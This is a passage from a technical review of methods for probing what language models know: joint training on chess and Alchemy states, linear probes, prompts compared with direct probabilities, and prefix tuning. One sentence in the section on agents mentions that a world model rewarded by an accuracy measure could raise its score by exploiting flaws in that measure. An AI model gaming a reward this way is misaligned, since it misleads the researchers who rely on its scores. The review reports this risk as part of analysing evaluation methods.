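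### Scoring a list of answers or letting the model write

The researcher could also let BART write the description, taking the most probable token at each step until it produces END. Generating a description of all seven beakers takes around 56 tokens, which requires much less computation than scoring 1,470 candidates. Each clause can also depend on the clauses before it, so the model is less likely to put the same unit of liquid in two beakers.

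But taking the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable description. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 0.6 as the amount and "2" a probability of 0.4. The most probable colour is "red" in both cases, with a probability of 0.4 after "1" and 0.9 after "2". Step-by-step writing produces "1 red", with a total probability of 0.24. Scoring the candidates finds "2 red", with 0.36.

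A model left to write freely may also produce an impossible state, such as a beaker with nine units. Scoring a list of possible states rules this out and makes marking easy, but it can hide a weakness. Even if the model gives all 210 descriptions a tiny probability, the most probable one still counts as its answer. Reporting the list's total probability would be useful.

The choice matters more for models that haven't trained on fixed answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from scoring by log probability and rigid answer matching, which often miss correct answers that use a synonym or paraphrase. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes letting the model answer freely and having a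 second language model check the answer against a reference. On two sets of difficult exam questions, this method agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with each other, while multiple choice agreed poorly. Several models also ranked differently under the two methods.

If the researcher uses a list of answers, the prompt may or may not include it. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes cloze scoring, which adds each answer to the question separately, from lettered scoring, in which the prompt lists the answers and the model picks A, B or C. The order of the answers can't affect cloze scoring, because the input never contains more than one of them. The read-out for Alchemy is a form of cloze scoring.

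Qian and colleagues found that such choices can reverse a comparison between models. They scored six Norwegian models, each with 2 billion parameters, under two setups, and the rankings were largely opposite (a rank correlation of −0.6). The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under one setup and last under the other. The setups differed in several respects, including the use of cloze or lettered answers, so we can't attribute the reversal to any single choice. In their wider tests, cloze scoring worked better for small models, and lettered scoring became more competitive as model size increased. Using several prompts consistently helped.

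Joint training avoids most of these difficulties by teaching the model one question and one way to phrase each answer. But with only one wording, we can't tell how much the result depends on it. To find out, a researcher would have to train several models with different translators and compare them, because a model trained to respond to START can't be expected to respond to an English question about the beakers.

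### When the prompted answer and the probabilities disagree

A prompted answer is a prediction of the next token, but it measures something different from the model's predictions in ordinary text. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can give the model this phrase and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the same two probabilities after the question. If the model's answers perfectly reflected its predictions in ordinary text, both methods would give the same result.

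Hu and Levy tested six models, from a Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to versions of GPT-3.5, on word prediction, the plausibility of events and grammar. Probabilities read directly from the models were nearly always at least as accurate as prompted answers. The two also agreed less the further the prompt was from next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a prompt may therefore mean only that the model handles the question badly, and Hu and Levy warn against treating it as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

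Their prompts contained no worked examples, and they leave open whether examples would bring the two measurements closer. Joint training gives the model thousands of examples of the question instead of a few. If the model still gives the wrong beaker contents after START, it is probably not because the question is unfamiliar.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. On pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, direct probabilities were more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, and prompting was more accurate from 70 billion up. The two methods still often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

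Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers reveal anything specific to that model. They compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of other models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The answers predicted a near-identical model's probabilities about as well as the model's own. So a correct prompted answer may show that models of this kind have learned some grammar, without showing what this particular model relies on when it continues a sentence.

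*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that prompting a model and reading its probabilities directly often give different results, but neither method was consistently more accurate, and no type of prompt was reliably best.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a case in which prompting works clearly better than comparing probabilities directly, and offers an explanation. He tested whether models understand emphasis. In reply to "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural, while capitalizing BOOK instead is odd. Across 17 models with up to 35 billion parameters, direct probabilities identified the natural sentence more often than chance. When he asked the models to choose between the two sentences, small models did worse, but some larger ones did much better,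 and the best reached 95.3 percent.

Pasternak suggests that models rarely produce unrequested capitals or bold type, which lowers the probability of both sentences and makes the difference between them less clear. If the sentences are already in the prompt, the model doesn't have to produce them. He tested this by marking emphasis with random punctuation, which is even less like normal output. Both methods lost accuracy, but direct probabilities lost more. The forced choice was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five. He covers only one area of language, and asking about one sentence at a time worked poorly throughout, so his result supports only the forced-choice prompt.

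State descriptions are also unusual text, and a language model that had never trained on them would probably give all of them low probabilities. Joint training solves this by training the model to write them. But BART can correctly state after START that a beaker is empty and still give a high probability to an instruction to pour from it. Toshniwal and colleagues therefore also test, without the START token, whether the instruction to which BART gives the highest probability can be carried out with the beakers' current contents.

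## What the joint-training experiments found

Toshniwal and colleagues ran their joint-training experiments in 2021 and 2022, on models that were small even then. The chess model has about 85 million parameters, and the BART-base model they used for Alchemy has 139 million. The results are for small models with limited data, and larger models might have needed the method less.

### Piece letters in chess games

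Toshniwal and colleagues took their games from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million. They removed duplicates and games with fewer than 10 or more than 150 moves, then drew training sets of 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. The model has the same architecture as the smallest GPT-2 but was trained only on these games.

The test consists of 1,000 positions from other games, each reached by a sequence of 51 to 100 moves that was not in the training data. The researchers did not ask about pawns, because pawns can move in so few ways. The table gives the percentage of legal answers when the prompt was about the piece the player moved next, and the perplexity per move on a separate set of games.

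| Training games | Notation | Legal starting square | Legal destination | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Plain UCI | – | 74.0 | 23.6 |
| 15,000 | RAP | 91.3 | 88.4 | 15.9 |
| 15,000 | AP | 99.2 | 87.0 | 16.2 |
| 50,000 | Plain UCI | – | 92.9 | 11.6 |
| 50,000 | RAP | 98.2 | 94.9 | 10.4 |
| 50,000 | AP | 99.9 | 94.7 | 10.0 |
| 200,000 | Plain UCI | – | 97.7 | 7.7 |
| 200,000 | RAP | 100.0 | 97.0 | 7.4 |
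| 200,000 | AP | 99.9 | 98.2 | 7.2 |

The plain model has no score for starting squares because it never saw a piece letter in training. The RAP model did almost as well when the prompt named a piece type that could move but didn't move next, scoring 89.3, 98.6 and 99.6 percent on the three training sets. So its success doesn't depend on the prompt matching the player's choice.

The researchers also counted how often the model named the exact square from which the player moved, though legality is the better measure of whether the model tracks where the pieces are. The model trained on 200,000 games named the exact square 91.8 percent of the time, while choosing at random among the legal squares would score 86.0 percent. Random choice scores this high because a player has only one king and usually at most one queen, so there is often only one legal answer. The model trained on 15,000 games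 scored 78.8 percent, below random choice, because some of its answers were illegal.

RAP helped most when training data was scarce. With 15,000 games, it cut the number of illegal destinations from 260 to 116 per 1,000 prompts. Nearly all of the improvement was in one type of mistake, choosing a square that the piece could never reach, such as one directly beside a bishop. These mistakes fell from 168 with the plain model to 20 with RAP. Blocked moves, including those through or onto a player's own pieces, rose from 48 to 58, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell only from 40 to 38. The letters name the type of the moving piece, and the model mostly learned from them how to track that type. They helped much less with the rest of the board.

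With 200,000 games, the plain model made only one mistake about the type of piece, so RAP had almost nothing left to correct. The share of legal destinations fell from 97.7 to 97.0 percent with RAP. That is a difference of seven prompts, about what chance would produce in a test of this size, and Toshniwal and colleagues give only one figure per setting. The drop is not good evidence that RAP did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit on this measure either. Perplexity still improved slightly.

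Despite the average of 97.7 percent, the plain model left the king in check in 7 of the 26 positions where the king was in check and the prompt named another piece. It made no such mistake in the 835 positions where the prompt named another piece and the king wasn't already in check. When the prompt named a randomly chosen movable piece instead of the player's own choice, the model failed in 16 of 33 positions with the king in check. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the model may be imitating common patterns from real games instead of applying a general rule. Some of these positions also offer no sensible move with the chosen piece, and real games contain few senseless moves for a model to learn from.

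The gains also depend on the architecture. RAP did not help an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the smallest training set, where its score for legal destinations fell from 60.2 to 59.5 percent. A larger Transformer did not make up for a lack of data either. When trained on 15,000 games in plain notation, a 24-layer model scored 67.8 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for the 12-layer model.

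Toshniwal and colleagues also limited a Transformer to the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves. The share of legal destinations fell from 74.0 to 69.5 percent on the small set and from 92.9 to 86.0 percent on the medium one. A model that reads only moves needs the game's history to reconstruct the board. For the large set they report 95.8 percent, but all five figures in that row are identical to those of the Performer, a Transformer that approximates attention with less computation. The Performer's separate error counts match its row, so the windowed model's row may be a copying mistake.

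### The linear probe for Alchemy

In Alchemy, Toshniwal and colleagues compared joint training with a diagnostic classifier by Li, Nye and Andreas, who had fine-tuned BART to predict the next instruction and then frozen its encoder, the half that reads the input. To find out what the fifth beaker contains, the researchers use their probe as follows:

1. Give the encoder the starting description and the instructions so far.
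2. Average the eight vectors at the tokens that describe the fifth beaker's starting contents.
3. Multiply this average by a trained matrix and add a trained bias.
4. Encode each candidate description, such as "the fifth beaker has 4 red", and average its vectors.
5. Choose the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with the result of step 3.

BART's encoder processes the whole input together, so the vectors for the words describing a beaker's starting contents can also contain information from later instructions about its present contents. Li, Nye and Andreas found that the word for the colour was the best single place to look for the present contents. Predictions from the vectors for a different beaker's description were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common state.

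| Method | Beakers correct (%) | All seven correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Assume that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Probe a network with random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 |
| Probe BART before training on Alchemy | 69.3 | 1.1 |
| Probe BART after training on Alchemy | 75.0 | 7.6 |

Most instructions affect only one or two beakers, so copying the starting description gives the correct contents for 62.7 percent of beakers. The probe's accuracy of 75.0 percent is only 12.3 points better. It was wrong about 13.3 percent of the beakers that had kept their starting contents and 44.6 percent of those that had changed. Its error rate also rose with every instruction, from 11.3 percent after one to 33.4 percent after four.

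### Joint training on Alchemy

Toshniwal and colleagues took the probe's scores from Li, Nye and Andreas and compared them with the scores of their own two methods, multitask learning and RAS. They trained on 14,628 examples and tested on 980. The last column gives results from a further test, in which the model must choose an instruction that can be carried out.

| Model | Perplexity | Beakers correct (%) | All seven correct (%) | Valid next instruction (%) |
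|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next instruction only, linear probe | 2.98 | 75.0 | 7.6 | 48 |
| Multitask learning | 2.91 | 92.2 | 57.8 | 70 |
| RAS | 2.91 | 90.1 | 49.3 | 74 |

Toshniwal and colleagues emphasise the gain of about 50 points in complete world states. This looks far more dramatic than the 17 points for single beakers, but it could largely be a result of scoring seven beakers at once. If a model is right about each beaker with probability a, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all seven right with probability a⁷:

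- Linear probe: 0.750⁷ ≈ 13.3 percent, against a measured 7.6.
- Multitask learning: 0.922⁷ ≈ 56.6 percent, against 57.8.
- RAS: 0.901⁷ ≈ 48.2 percent, against 49.3.

The two jointly trained models get all seven beakers right almost exactly as often as they would if their mistakes on each beaker were independent. The differences of about one point are within sampling error for 980 examples. Independent mistakes would also produce the gap between the two methods, since RAS is 2.1 points worse per beaker, which becomes about 8.4 points when all seven must be right.

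The linear probe gets fewer complete states right than it would if its mistakes on different beakers were independent, and the table of baselines suggests why. Assuming that nothing has changed gives the correct state for 62.7 percent of beakers. If mistakes were independent, this baseline would get 0.627⁷, or 3.8 percent, of complete states right. It gets 0.0 percent because every text includes at least one changed beaker. The probe's mistakes are also concentrated on changed beakers, so it can be right about most beakers and still get at least one wrong in nearly every text.

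About 37.3 percent of beakers have changed, and the multitask model gets 7.8 percent of all beakers wrong. Even if all its mistakes were on changed beakers, it would still get 79 percent of those right, compared with 55 percent for the linear probe. The improvement therefore can't come only from copying the starting description more reliably.

The comparison is unequal, however, because joint training adjusts every weight in BART to produce the correct state, while the probe trains only a matrix and a bias on top of frozen vectors. In an appendix, Li, Nye and Andreas report training a full BART decoder to write out the state from the encoder's vectors. It got 53.5 percent of complete states right, compared with 7.55 percent for the linear probe and 0 percent for a decoder on a randomly initialised network. Multitask learning is only 4.3 points better than the full decoder, so most of its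 apparent advantage over the linear probe could come from having a stronger component to read the information out. Toshniwal and colleagues compare their method only with the linear probe.

Another weakness is that Toshniwal and colleagues drew their 980 test examples from the same 245 validation texts they used to decide when to stop training. The original data from Long and colleagues includes 899 separate test texts, but the study reports no results for them. It also reports only one figure for each model, without showing how much that figure would vary if the training were repeated. Each model took only a couple of hours to train, so repeating the training several times would have been practical.

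The drop in perplexity from 2.98 to 2.91, about 2 percent, is especially hard to interpret without them. Still, learning to report the state did not make the model worse at predicting instructions, which is mildly encouraging.

### Can the model choose an instruction that makes sense?

Toshniwal and colleagues wrote 100 inputs and 100 candidate instructions to test whether the state affects which instruction the model chooses. For each input, the model scores all the candidates, and its answer counts as correct if someone could carry out the most probable one. Choosing candidates at random gives an accuracy of 45.56 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.65.

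The baseline scored 48, multitask learning 70 and RAS 74. With 100 items, each score has a standard error of four to five points. The 22-point gap between the baseline and multitask learning is about three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that RAS makes the best use of the state information it has learned, but its four-item lead over multitask learning is too small to show this. The conclusion is plausible because RAS is the method that trains the model to continue from a written state.

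They also conclude from the baseline's score that a model trained only on instructions has most likely not learned to use the state when predicting the next instruction. This conclusion conflicts with an earlier experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas, who took two texts with the same starting state. An instruction empties the first beaker in one text and the second beaker in the other. They encoded both texts and replaced the first text's vectors for the second beaker with those from the second text. If BART uses the information in these vectors, it should now treat both beakers as empty.

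After the replacement, 57.7 percent of BART's instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent for the two original encodings. For T5, a similar model, the figure was 75.4 percent, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent. Without the replacement, 96.2 percent of BART's instructions were compatible with the first text, in which the first beaker was empty.

Differences between the two tests may explain why the same kind of model did so well here and performed near chance on the other. Li, Nye and Andreas used instructions generated from a template, which are more regular than the crowd workers' sentences in the other test. They also had the model generate an instruction, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues gave it a list and took the option with the highest total probability. That rule favours short, common sentences, so it may have hidden some of the model's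 information about the state. The baseline's score of 48 out of 100 on Toshniwal and colleagues' test is poor, but it is compatible with a true accuracy in the high fifties, and the evidence as a whole doesn't show that the baseline makes no use of the state.

One of the two jointly trained models still chose an impossible instruction for 26 of the 100 inputs, and the other did so for 30.

### Training on labels from another model

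Toshniwal's experiment used fiction from BookCorpus, a collection of books. No program can calculate the true state of ordinary prose, so he annotated the fiction with his coreference system. Human annotators had labelled the system's training data, but nobody had to label the fiction.

Toshniwal annotated text by adding mentions of the same person or thing in brackets, as in "i [ i ] 'm holding my [ i ] breath". Using the most recent mention in the brackets gave lower perplexity than using the first. He also cut long mentions to five tokens and left out entities that occur only once.

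He fine-tuned two copies of GPT-2 medium, one on plain text and the other on text with some mentions annotated for coreference. He tested both on LAMBADA, in which the model has to predict the last word of a passage of about four or five sentences. People selected passages whose last word can be guessed from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. In one example, a character asks Fawn and Stella to come over and then addresses Stella, who eventually replies. The last word is the name of the person who replies. The model trained on plain text predicted "fawn", and the model trained on annotated text correctly predicted "stella".

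Accuracy rose from 59.1 percent for the plain model to 61.3 percent for the coreference model. Both models had trained on fiction, so the style of the text alone doesn't explain the improvement. The gain was clearest for nouns and names, where tracking people and things should matter most. Perplexity hardly changed, from 4.59 to 4.58. The coreference model also got some predictions wrong that the plain model got right, such as predicting "jenny" instead of "horses" in a passage about expensive horses. Toshniwal reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how stable the 2.2-point gain is.

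This experiment doesn't need true states for training, because a coreference system that is right most of the time can provide useful labels for any amount of text. But measuring what the model has learned still requires reliable answers. If the coreference system regularly confuses two characters, a model that copies its mistakes will match its labels perfectly. LAMBADA avoids this problem because the last word comes from the book, but it only tests how the labels affect ordinary prediction. Toshniwal doesn't report whether the model could fill in the brackets correctly if prompted, so the experiment tests only the training half of probing via prompting.

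### Letting the model write its own notes

RAP trains a chess model to write piece letters, but the games the model reads at test time don't include them. In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) let the model add the letters itself. The model reads the input token by token. Whenever its most probable next token begins a note, it writes the note, which becomes part of the text it reads from then on. In chess, the note is the letter of the piece on the starting square, so c2 c4 becomes c2 P c4.

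The experiments compared three fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 base. One answers directly, one writes its reasoning in a "scratchpad" after reading the whole input, and one writes Self-Notes as it reads. Two of the tasks were naming the chess piece on a given square and predicting where it would move. In a third, the model follows a short program and gives the final value of a variable. The Self-Notes for this task state each new value, for example "print e e = 4". Some test inputs were longer than any in the training data.

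| Task | Direct answer | Scratchpad | Self-Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece type, up to 80 moves | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Piece type, 81 moves or more | 82.9 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Destination of move, up to 80 moves | 49.0 | 37.0 | 50.8 |
| Destination of move, 81 moves or more | 39.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |
| Value of variable, 2–100 statements | 44.6 | 72.2 | 95.5 |
| Value of variable, 101–200 statements | 24.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 |

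Writing down the pieces makes little difference in games of familiar length but raises accuracy by about 12 points in longer ones. The scratchpad does just as well on this task, so it doesn't matter when the model writes them down. The timing matters a great deal in the program task, because the scratchpad model has to copy out all the statements and find the right place for each value, while the Self-Notes model can write each value directly after the statement that changes it.

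Both kinds of notes help because they give the model more labels in training and more computation at test time, but the comparison with direct answers can't separate these effects. Joint training without notes provides only the extra labels. Self-Notes added about two points on the predicted destinations, which suggests that neither extra labels nor extra computation helps much when the answer depends on strategy as well as on the state.

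Lanchantin and colleagues also describe a way to train when only some examples have notes. They put a special token at the start of each example without notes. The token indicates the format of the example, so leaving it out at test time leads the model to write notes. RAP does not use a token to distinguish the two formats.

### Written states in later agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers often trained models to write out states for a different purpose, to make the models better agents. An agent is a model that acts in an environment, such as a web browser or a game, and observes the results. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025), arguably the clearest successor in method, trains a language model to predict the next state as ordinary text and uses the same weights to choose actions.

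Unlike multitask learning on Alchemy, *Agent Learning via Early Experience* trains the model in sequence, first to predict states as a warm-up and then to choose actions. If the agent enters an invalid date on a web page, for example, the text to predict includes the resulting error message.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction to seven domains, including web search, the command line and Android. In many of these domains the environment already produces text, so researchers don't have to write a state translator. But the agent may observe only part of the world state. A command's output needn't list every file on the computer, and a model can predict that output correctly without keeping track of the other files.

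Training can improve such predictions considerably. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports accuracy on 512 unseen examples from each of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 16.8 to 76.2 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and from 18.9 to 73.8 percent on τ² Bench, where the model also has to predict what a user will say. The same accuracy measure had served as the training reward, so a model could have raised its score by exploiting flaws in the measure. To address this, the researchers added a blinded evaluation by two human annotators.

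*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Alchemy. Nasir and colleagues train an agent in a grid world to produce a short text about its position, inventory, goals and progress. The environment's rules generate the correct text automatically. They report that, across 60 tasks with infrequent rewards, the method solved complex environments in which standard reinforcement learning failed completely. However, the text comes from an extra output component, separate from the one that chooses the agent's actions. In this respect the method resembles a diagnostic classifier trained together with the model.

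*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) does without labels for the correct state. A teacher model writes a state, a series of edits to it, and a prediction of what the agent will observe next. The researchers keep only the examples in the right format whose final prediction is good enough, and train another model on them. They then use reinforcement learning to reward written states and edits that lead to good predictions. This goes further than Toshniwal's coreference experiment, which had labels from a system trained on human annotations. It also makes the written state harder to trust as a description, since a state can contain a false statement that doesn't affect the next observation.

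It is less certain that better predictions lead to better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) says that many recent methods share this expectation and sets out to test it. An earlier result is mixed. *Enhancing Visual Planning with Auxiliary Tasks and Multi-token Prediction* (2025) trained a model to plan actions from visual input and also to describe the future states of objects in short texts. For plans of three actions, leaving out the state descriptions lowered the success rate by only 0.1 percent, and for plans of four, the model did best without them. The descriptions came from a language model's general knowledge of what objects are usually like before an action, so they may have been less accurate than the states in chess or Alchemy.

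Larger models can also report some states without special training. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a starting state and a series of updates. Nearly all the models answered almost perfectly when there were no updates. After two updates, accuracy fell sharply for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and for older models such as GPT-3.5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and GPT-4o kept acceptable accuracy after more updates, particularly when they wrote out their reasoning first. Even these stronger models are now old, so the need for joint training on simple states has probably shrunk since Toshniwal and colleagues' experiments.

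*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) returns to chess and prompts a model to write out the whole board after a series of moves. It proposes scoring the answer by comparing the legal moves on the predicted board with those on the true one, so that the penalty for a misplaced piece depends on how much it changes the legal moves. Extending the comparison several moves ahead makes the score more informative but requires much more computation. A correct board is strong evidence that the model has tracked the game, but a wrong one may only reflect errors in producing the format.

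## The version that keeps the model frozen and learns a prefix

Joint training changes the language model the researcher wants to examine. In this version, Li and colleagues keep GPT-2 frozen and train only a prefix for each of their five OntoNotes tasks.

Li and colleagues tried the simpler method of writing an instruction in English, such as "classify the named entity into the following categories", but GPT-2 did poorly. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had met the same problem with GPT-2 and BART, and reported that only the much larger GPT-3 could follow such instructions. They reasoned that if the word "Barack" makes a model much more likely to write "Obama" next, some longer context might steer it through a whole task, and that this context needn't consist of real words. Prefix tuning therefore learns the context as a series of continuous vectors. Li and Liang wanted to save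 storage by using one copy of GPT-2 for many tasks, each with its own small prefix. When generating text from tables of data, they got results comparable to full fine-tuning while training 0.1 percent as many parameters.

### How the prefix enters each layer

For attention, a Transformer layer computes three vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares i's query with the key of every token up to and including i, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the values:

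z_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, with w_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d) and j running from 0 to i.

Here d is the length of the vectors. The rest of the layer combines z_i with token i's old activation to produce the token's activation for the next layer.

Prefix tuning puts T extra positions before the text and numbers them −T to −1, so j now runs from −T to i. Each of these "virtual tokens" consists of a key and a value at every layer, which training adjusts directly. The tokens have no words or activations, and they need no queries because GPT-2 computes nothing at their positions.

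To label "a day" in "The strike lasted a day", Li and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Give GPT-2 the sentence, a separator, the words "a day" and the end token.
2. At every layer, add the learned keys and values, so that each real token can attend to them as well as to the text.
3. Take the last layer's activation at the end token and compute the probability of each label symbol.
4. During training, adjust the keys and values to make DATE more probable.

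Every sentence in a task gets the same prefix. The prefix has 200 virtual tokens in the three tasks about a single phrase and 20 in the two about a pair of phrases. Li and colleagues trained each prefix for one pass through the training data.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, rearranged the attention formula to isolate the effect of the prefix. For one attention head, the new output is

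(1 − λ) · h + λ · Δh,

where h is the output without a prefix, λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and Δh is a weighted average of the prefix's values. Suppose a token's attention scores, after exponentiation, add up to 3 for the text and 1 for the prefix. Then λ is 1/4, and the prefix replaces a quarter of the head's output.

The formula also implies that, for a given query, the prefix doesn't change how the remaining attention is divided among the words of the text. A prefix can make a later layer attend to different words, but only by changing the activations that layer receives.

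### Accurate on the trained model, useless on the reset one

Li and colleagues compared the prefix with two diagnostic classifiers, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Each cell gives the percentage of correct labels on the trained model, then on the random-weight copy.

| Task | Prefix | MLP | Linear probe | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 94.28 / 13.14 | 94.01 / 47.89 | 89.56 / 38.84 | 12.58 |
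| Constituent type | 86.66 / 35.98 | 82.09 / 45.24 | 71.32 / 42.67 | 35.66 |
| Entity type | 93.81 / 15.91 | 88.43 / 35.87 | 87.81 / 29.81 | 15.91 |
| Semantic role | 85.46 / 33.36 | 84.13 / 53.05 | 77.43 / 47.99 | 33.36 |
| Coreference | 90.54 / 78.33 | 87.05 / 78.33 | 81.21 / 78.33 | 78.33 |

On the trained model, the prefix was the most accurate of the three on every task. On the reset model, it did no better than always guessing the most common label on three tasks, and barely better on the other two. Li and colleagues conclude that the prefix is good at extracting what GPT-2 knows and learns much less by itself than the classifiers do. They argue that a probe that could learn the tasks by itself should have made some progress on the reset model too.

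The prefix may lead on the trained model simply because the prompt repeats the phrase to be labelled after the whole sentence. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its vector for a phrase doesn't depend on the words that follow. In "Jordan borders Iraq", a diagnostic classifier has to label "Jordan" from a vector that GPT-2 computed before it read "borders Iraq", when the name could still have been a person's. When the prompt repeats "Jordan", GPT-2 can use the rest of the sentence to interpret it. A fairer comparison would give the classifiers the vectors from the repeated phrase. The linear probe was also at a disadvantage because it used only the last layer, while the MLP used a learned mixture of all twelve.

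### The control task gives the opposite result

Li and colleagues also ran the probes on a control task with random part-of-speech tags, as Hewitt and Liang had done. The last column of the table gives each probe's selectivity.

| Model | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
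| Trained | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Reset | Prefix | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Reset | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Reset | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

On the trained model, the prefix got 74.48 percent of the random tags right, while always guessing the most common tag would have got 6.58 percent. By this measure it is the least selective of the three probes. This surprised Li and colleagues, who questioned the control task. Hewitt and Liang had written that control tasks "by construction can only be learned by the probe itself". Li and colleagues argue that a probe should then learn the random tags equally well from any representation. But all three probes did much worse on the reset model, where the prefix's accuracy fell to 7.66 percent. Control accuracy must therefore depend on the representation as well as the probe.

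They are right about that, but it doesn't support the claim that the prefix learns little. To memorise that "day" has the tag for an adverb, a probe has to recognise "day", and a trained GPT-2 makes words easier to recognise. But the researchers assigned the tags at random, so GPT-2's training data can't have contained them, and the prefix must have learned them from its own labelled examples. A prefix attached to a trained GPT-2 can therefore memorise a great many arbitrary labels, even if a prefix attached to a reset one can't. Researchers want to use the probe on trained models, so its ability to memorise labels on those models is what matters.

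These results don't show that the 94.28 percent on real parts of speech came from memorising, since the prefix may have used grammatical information that GPT-2 already had. But on the control task figures, the prefix is slightly more able to learn a task than the MLP.

Some evidence suggests that learned prompts memorise badly. In *Quantifying Adaptability in Pre-trained Language Models with 500 Tasks*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to teach T5-base 1,000 random word pairs. Full fine-tuning eventually learned them perfectly and generally converged after about 20,000 updates. A learned prompt needed more than 200,000 updates before it began to do anything useful. But that prompt had only 100 vectors, all at the input, while a GPT-2 prefix of 200 virtual tokens has 4,800, a key and a value for each token in each of 12 layers. The task was also harder, because the answer could be any of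 many words instead of one of 48 tags.

### Why a reset model can hide what a prompt learns

In the earlier paper *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) trained prompts to make BERT complete facts, such as a person's place of birth. They warned that testing a prompt on a randomly reset network may underestimate how much the prompt can learn from the training data, because prompts are harder to optimise on such a network.

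In their results, AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for prompts made of real tokens, got no facts right on the reset BERT. On the trained BERT, it still learned which answers were common in the training data. For six types of fact, its prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95 percent of the time. A prompt can therefore fail completely on a reset model and still learn from the labels when trained on a working one.

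Zhong and colleagues' own method, which learns continuous vectors, did get some facts right on the reset network, mostly by giving the most common answer. To estimate how much of its success came from the training data, they separated the facts that simple models could guess after seeing that data from the rest. Compared with handwritten prompts, the learned vectors raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on the guessable facts and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the others. Learned prompts are apparently better both at guessing and at getting facts out of BERT. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, still leaves open whether optimised prompts add knowledge to the model.

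A similar split would be useful for Li and colleagues' tasks. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's work suggests that a probe can label many of the OntoNotes entity phrases from memory, but Li and colleagues don't report how well the prefix does on the remaining phrases.

A learned prefix can sometimes work on a random network. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) learned six vectors to put before the input of an untrained Transformer with one attention layer. With this prefix, the network's predictions of coin flips were close to the best possible for sequences of up to 50 flips, the length used to train the prefix, but deteriorated quickly on longer ones. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM.

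Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove a more general result for a network with one attention layer and entirely random weights. For any function in a broad class, there is almost surely a learned-style prompt of continuous vectors that makes the network approximate it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected squared error shrinks with the length n of the prompt as

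n^(−2α / (2α + d)),

where α describes how smooth the function is and d is the number of dimensions of its domain. With α = 1 and d = 2, a prompt four times as long halves the squared error. Hsu and Lai calculate the prompt by solving equations instead of training it, so their proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find it, and GPT-2 has twelve layers. But these results make it hard to attribute the failure on the reset GPT-2 to some general inability of prompts to learn.

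Two features of the experiment may explain the failure better. Li and Liang found that training a prefix's numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and starting values, so they generated the numbers with an extra network during training and discarded that network afterwards. A single pass through the data may also not have been enough for a prefix on a random network.

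The other feature is that the label has to be predicted at the end token. A diagnostic classifier gets the vector at the phrase itself, which still contains much of the word's identity even in a random network. With the prefix, that information has to reach the end token through attention layers that were never trained to carry it there. This would handicap the prefix on the reset GPT-2 even if it were capable of learning the labels. Longer training and a classifier that reads only the end token would help test both explanations.

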